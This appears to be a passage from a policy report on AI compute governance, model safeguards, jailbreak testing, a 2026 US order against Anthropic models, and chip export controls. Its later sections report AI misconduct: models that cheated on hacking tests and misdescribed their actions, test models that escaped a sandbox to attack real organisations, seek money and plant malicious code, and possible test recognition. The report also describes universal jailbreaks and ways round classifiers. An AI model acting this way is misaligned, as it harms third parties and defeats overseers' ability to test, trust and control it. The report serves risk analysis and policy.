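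The main results also rest on one benchmark, although a check on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, gave similar results. The sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. They calculated compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). For large proprietary models, both numbers are estimates from an outside website. Without those estimates, GPT-4.5 drops out and the top model becomes DeepSeek V3, which was trained with about one-sixtieth as much compute. Scale is still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier.

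### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how well a model can do if its developer makes good use of a given amount of pre-training compute. They use about 7,000 sets of results on six benchmarks to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models with that much compute exceed. They fit a curve to the models of one period, then check how many models from the next period score above it.

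On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of models that fell under the previous period's curve was within two percentage points of the intended share. On MMLU-Pro, models could reach about 56% with 10²⁴ FLOP. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the earlier curve. Matching the intended share is a fairly weak test, because a single ceiling that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

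Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain on MMLU-Pro, but in their regression, all of it came before the middle of 2024. Zhang and colleagues found a stable curve on the same benchmark, but their first period ends in June 2024. Both studies are consistent with fast progress on this benchmark until then and little for some time afterwards, at least among models that don't reason at length.

Small models also do better on one of the two kinds of benchmark than on the other. In the latest data, the best models with 13 billion weights reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models keep a clear lead. Some of those small models still took a lot of compute to train, because a developer can train a small model on a huge amount of text. Among recently released models, the best mathematics scores rose mainly for those that used the most compute.

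### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, begin by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

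C = k ln(F) + b

Here k measures the effect of compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. k is estimated by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore keep C constant while ln(F) falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, using about one-sixth of the previous year's compute.

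This result is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks whichever model reaches a given level of capability with the least compute, and includes gains from post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and ends with its author's own guess. The last column of the table below extends each rate over three years.

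| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed | FLOP needed in three years for what takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 5 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 10²³ |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 × 10²² to 5 × 10²⁰ |

This range is too wide for a regulator to plan much around, but it suggests that the threefold yearly fall Scher and colleagues cite in their treaty proposal may be an underestimate. If so, a fixed cap on training would lose its effect sooner than they assume.

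However, some methods help more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measures, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. Epoch AI reports that in the study's experiments the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have increased efficiency only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over the same period. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a cap on training compute would also hold back some algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

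### Distillation and developers with less compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies that are so heavily outspent can make up the difference by using compute more efficiently.

Companies that are behind could invent better methods, but the leading companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Those behind could also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, especially when the companies that are behind publish their models. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps whoever is behind.

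Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, show how much of a large model's ability a smaller one can keep. R1 scores 97.3% on the MATH benchmark and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with only 1.5 billion scores 83.9% on MATH but 33.8% on GPQA. Small models seem to retain mathematical skill much better than scientific knowledge.

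There is less evidence on broader abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks, and a developer that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

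If this estimate is right, a rival with half the leader's compute could reach rough parity through distillation, while one with a tenth would stay behind. Export controls would then work better if the leader also limited the access that rivals need for distillation.

### Whether the advantage of scale shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over one whose budget stays the same. They start from an empirical rule for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

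L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute reduces the first part of the loss but not the 1.7, which is a floor. Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the second developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the first, but the gap still shrinks because both models are approaching the floor.

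One objection is that a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in usefulness. If a task has five steps that must all be done correctly, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 59% of the time, while one that is 80% reliable succeeds 33% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the large developer's lead lasts longer on tasks with more steps. They also accept that the lead might never shrink in contests where each side looks for the other's weaknesses, and computer security seems to be such a contest.

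Their model also assumes that developers train on a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning lets a model acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, so the floor may not apply to models trained that way, as the paper acknowledges. The data don't settle the matter either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores between cheap models and the best ones available had narrowed quickly, but the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing.

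I don't expect the lead that compute gives to disappear soon, but a capability that only the leader has today will probably become cheap. A government worried about a rival cares about the lead, but one worried about amateurs with pathogens should care more about the falling cost.

### Reasoning and inference

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, so total FLOP was a reasonable guide to capability. Reasoning models changed this, according to writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with additional training that likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That training, together with longer reasoning before each answer, raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77% and on MATH Level 5 from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made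 almost no difference.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. A newer model can even need less total training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

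Inference compute is a further complication because it can partly replace training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a proposed rule under which doubling one makes up for halving the other. Under that rule, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could get the same performance by using ten times as much inference compute on every answer. That would be affordable for a few attempts to break into a bank, but too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users.

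These changes make a training run's total FLOP less informative about what a model can do, but they don't make chips less important. Export controls on chips still limit reinforcement learning and inference as well as pre-training. Thresholds based on training compute, however, capture a shrinking part of what makes a model capable.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Later evidence about individual models supports Sara Hooker's 2024 objection that compute is an uneven and changing guide to risk. Mertens and colleagues find that, even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. A very efficient model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well above California's threshold.

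Hooker has since argued that bigger models are not reliably better. Zhang and colleagues examined this claim and found that it held much more strongly for mathematics than for MMLU-Pro. They also reduced the benchmark scores to three underlying factors, which account for about 95% of the variation between models. Only one of the three clearly rises with compute.

These studies measure knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, not danger. A model that does well on these tests may or may not be able to attack a power grid. Compute is therefore a less reliable indicator of risk than of capability, and even its link to capability is uncertain.

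Defenders of thresholds answer that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth testing. The writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI largely agree, and add that auditors can check a model's compute after training and compare it between companies. They also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute, which fits what Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier. Testing a harmless model is a relatively minor mistake, so a threshold can be useful even if it leads to many such mistakes.

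Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the same article gives three reasons why it could become more common:

- A unit of compute does more in some stages of training than in others. A FLOP spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training, but the law counts them equally.
- Much of the compute behind a model may not count at all. A distilled model benefits from its teacher's training, and reinforcement learning often relies on separate reward models that score the answers. Generating synthetic data for a model called phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training budget. Biden's executive order did not count that compute.
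- Tools and inference compute add capability after training.

Legislators could reduce the first two problems by counting more kinds of compute and weighting some more heavily, although nobody yet knows what the weights should be. No definition of training compute can solve the last problem, so they would have to retest models as people find new ways to use them.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models should rise as developers train with more compute, but one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 5 × 10²³ within three years. That is less than the training compute of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023 that scored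 30% on MMLU-Pro.

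## Whether measures applied to models change their behaviour, and for how long

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, so training compute can't explain why they behave differently. Anthropic launched both on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Comparing them comes close to an experiment that changes the safeguards and holds training compute constant.

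### One model with two sets of safeguards

Most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that determine which requests Fable 5 passes to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user whenever this happens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5. On the hacking tasks Anthropic used to test the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress.

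Anthropic can also combine the safeguards differently for different users. Mythos 5's first users got a version without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for approved biologists that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the hacking ones. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic again limited the Mythos version to vetted partners.

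The classifiers do not change the model's own tendencies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 deceived users or cooperated with misuse about as rarely as Opus 4.8, and it expected the same of Fable 5 because it is the same model as Mythos 5. If the model had tended to deceive people during ordinary office work, classifiers that look for hacking and biology would not have helped. They also wouldn't restrain someone who stole the weights and ran them on other machines.

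Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and others that are probably innocent, which the company calls a safety margin. Someone who tricks a classifier often gets answers only to requests in this margin, and those answers are unlikely to do harm. Biologists and chemists bore much of the burden, since at launch Fable 5 passed most questions about their subjects to Opus 4.8.

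Anthropic hid other limits at first. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits may also lead outside testers to conclude that a model lacks an ability that has only been restricted.

The visible safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, which lets someone use a model almost as if it had no safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic doubts that any developer can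 rule out such jailbreaks, and tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them first. It also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns dangerous material.

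Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, they first used an automatic filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. To simulate an attack, they then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. By the researchers' measure, filtering was more than ten times as effective as existing safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

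This is better evidence about cause and effect than the comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5, because the researchers controlled the training and could compare models trained on different data. But the models were small, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from its other knowledge of biology. The small filtered models could also use dangerous information once someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects less when a model is connected to the internet.

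Filtering training data probably suits biology better than computer security. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, and a developer can remove it without much loss to most users. The skills used to attack software overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so a model trained without them might program poorly. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

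### What British government testers have found

UKTN (2025) reports that the time the AI Security Institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak has risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. The need for several hours of expert work may stop an amateur, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily arrange such work.

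Developers seem to have achieved this improvement through deliberate work on safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Xander Davies credits engineering investment and finds only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Developers therefore have little reason to expect larger training runs alone to bring better safeguards.

The institute has also studied behaviour that no user asked for. It gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules, then counted how often they broke those rules, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

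| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of its 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. That supports the view that developers can improve behaviour without limiting capability, although the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which training methods helped.

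The cheating was hard to detect by asking the models, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often claimed that a forbidden action was allowed. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. Tests can also understate misbehaviour if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual, as GPT-6 Astra may.

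Independent evidence of this kind may become scarcer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold their next releases from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

### How long a safeguard lasts

On a hosted model, a safeguard lasts as long as the developer maintains it. The developer can repair a weakness for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The developer can also loosen a safeguard just as quickly if it annoys customers, unless a law or a published commitment prevents this.

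The developer of an open-weight model loses this control on the day of release, and a later version with stronger safeguards doesn't replace the copies people already have. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that such models are easier to misuse. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases and the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI.

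Open-weight models also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model matters. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap also applied to Fable 5, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Results for two models are weak evidence about a third, but they suggest that defenders should plan on months of protection rather than the full year imagined earlier for Astra.

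According to RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This may be partly because their use is easier to document. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their customers do and publish reports about it, while nobody can observe everyone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### Agents that reached real systems

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model on hacking exercises. It had removed their guardrails and placed them in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to try to cheat on a test. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that nobody had told them to do this, and that OpenAI took several days to realise what had happened.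 The models also hacked other companies.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. One model had tried to get money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a public software repository.

On 28 July, the AI Security Institute's monitoring detected data leaving one of its own test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. The institute reports that staff ended all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to deceive.

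These incidents are poor evidence about the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. OpenAI had removed the guardrails, and the institute had disabled some cybersecurity safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. The institute says its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses frontier models. The incidents do show that, when those safeguards are missing, capable models may attack real targets without being asked.

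Testers who leave a model's safeguards on may underestimate what a thief could do with the weights, but if they switch the safeguards off, they need a sandbox that the model can't escape. The Center for AI Safety expects more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down, because AI is improving much faster than computer security. If it is right, pre-release testing can itself be dangerous, and governments can't assume that every developer should test as thoroughly as possible.

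### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department issued its order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after they launched. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed officials of the launch date several times beforehand and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials that had been planned for another topic. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

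On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026).

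Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order lasted 18 days, and its legal basis remains doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether export rules applied. Customers receive Fable 5's answers but never its weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer of technology.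 The essay finds that reply weak, because the rules also exempt software that people could reverse-engineer with enough effort. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. That is a good argument about weights on a hard drive, but the order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers.

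### What each side said about the reason

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. He cited a rule about exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restrictions to people from every foreign country. When he lifted the restrictions, his statement referred to a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

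Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation when he testified to Congress in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, but he did not publish that evaluation. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that assesses such risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged that no other departments had reviewed the decision, and said the rules did not require it.

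Anonymous officials were more specific. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Commerce acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A person familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously enough. These accounts mix two reasons for restricting the model: a faulty safeguard that needs repair, and weak government security, which would call for a delay even if the safeguard were sound.

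Anthropic disputed that it had a serious fault to repair. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process based on technical facts.

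Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask.

### The effect on risk

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how many attacks the order prevented. The order stopped all use of Fable 5, both harmful and legitimate. Its effect on attacks depends on how much an attacker could do with Fable 5 that they couldn't do with other available models.

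Anthropic's published evidence suggests that the order prevented very little harm, at least from the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, and its evidence covers only the jailbreak that Amazon found. If someone had discovered a much broader one during the 18 days the order was in force, the order would have prevented more harm than these tests suggest.

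The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. They probably kept the earlier Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the loss may have been modest. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations had been using the preview since April and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

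The most measurable change came from a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine programming. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong when the government withdrew the model, which makes the jailbreak a weaker justification for the order. Anthropic might have trained the same classifier without an order, though perhaps less quickly.

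Some of the order's consequences outlast it. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to bring back the licences if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal", so the order may influence releases it did not cover.

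Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have made the dispute on the afternoon of 12 June more concrete, although someone independent would still have had to do the scoring.

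## Whether controls on compute hold in practice

Controls on chips have to work across many separate sales by manufacturers, resellers and data-centre operators in dozens of countries, whereas the order against Fable 5 had to reach only one company. The longest test of chip controls is the American effort to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, which began in October 2022 and has changed direction several times.

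### What the United States has barred and reopened

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made a chip for the Chinese market, the H800, that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

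In October 2023 BIS replaced its communication speed test for chips with a test of performance density, which is a chip's processing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that BIS extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries.

Nvidia then sold the H20, a chip that fitted the new limits. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. It argues that more efficient software has eroded the advantage that the controls were meant to give the United States. The example is good evidence that a company can build a strong model with chips just below the limit, but weaker evidence that the limit made no difference, because Tencent might have built a better model with better chips.

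BIS also tried to make it harder for China to produce substitutes. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

The broadest rule never took effect in practice. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

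Since then the government has loosened some chip controls and tightened others. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course that summer. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain more powerful chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. By July, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip the government had approved for sale to China, according to World Journal's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片*. The newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, B300 and GB300, remained barred.

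China has also restricted imports of American chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the company as having evaded both American export controls and Chinese import controls. If Chinese developers are short of chips, their own government's restrictions may be part of the reason. A simple comparison of their compute before and after an American rule would combine the effects of both governments' policies.

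### Renting chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them without importing anything, and BIS previously advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there provided computing to customers in China.

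The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discouraged companies from renting advanced chips to Chinese firms before it tried to ban the practice. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms could raise suspicions of a military or weapons purpose, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. In 2026 it confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This covered foreign subsidiaries that buy chips but left unclear when a Chinese company could rent them.

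### The rule of November 2026

BIS directly addressed the renting of advanced chips in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

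The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. This figure and those below use Nvidia's approximate peak speeds.

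| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 220 |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. The B300's rating is high partly because it is very fast at four-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them.

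The threshold is low compared with what frontier training requires. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, 760 H100s would complete about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and would need more than 50 years to complete the example's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they could fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, or run perhaps 20 copies of a large model if each copy needs a few dozen chips. The rule is therefore much better suited to preventing large training runs than to preventing the use of existing models.

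The Diffusion Rule had a more generous exemption, but it measured the chips a buyer received in a year. It allowed up to 26.9 million TPP without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The new threshold counts the computing available to all the covered companies that use a data centre, so several small Chinese customers could together push an operator over it.

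Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing their chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites networked to share resources and work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest.

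The rule also covers changes after a sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point, even if another company imported the chips. A centre that was already providing large amounts of computing to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, or it may lose access to future exports. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts that deadline at 17 February 2027.

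The exporter must do much of the checking, including finding out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. The controls also apply if a customer from elsewhere rents the chips and trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. These checks resemble the ones that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies, but here the penalty for poor record keeping is having to get an export licence.

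Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS and the system can't generate new content. To check this, a regulator would need to know quite a lot about what a customer is running, so even a strict compute-focused rule sometimes depends on information about models.

Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in all five. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller files monthly reports, but the data-centre rule still applies to them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. Other governments may help with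 enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

### Dropping the control on weights

In the same rule, the government tightened a compute-focused measure and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its model-focused control on model weights.

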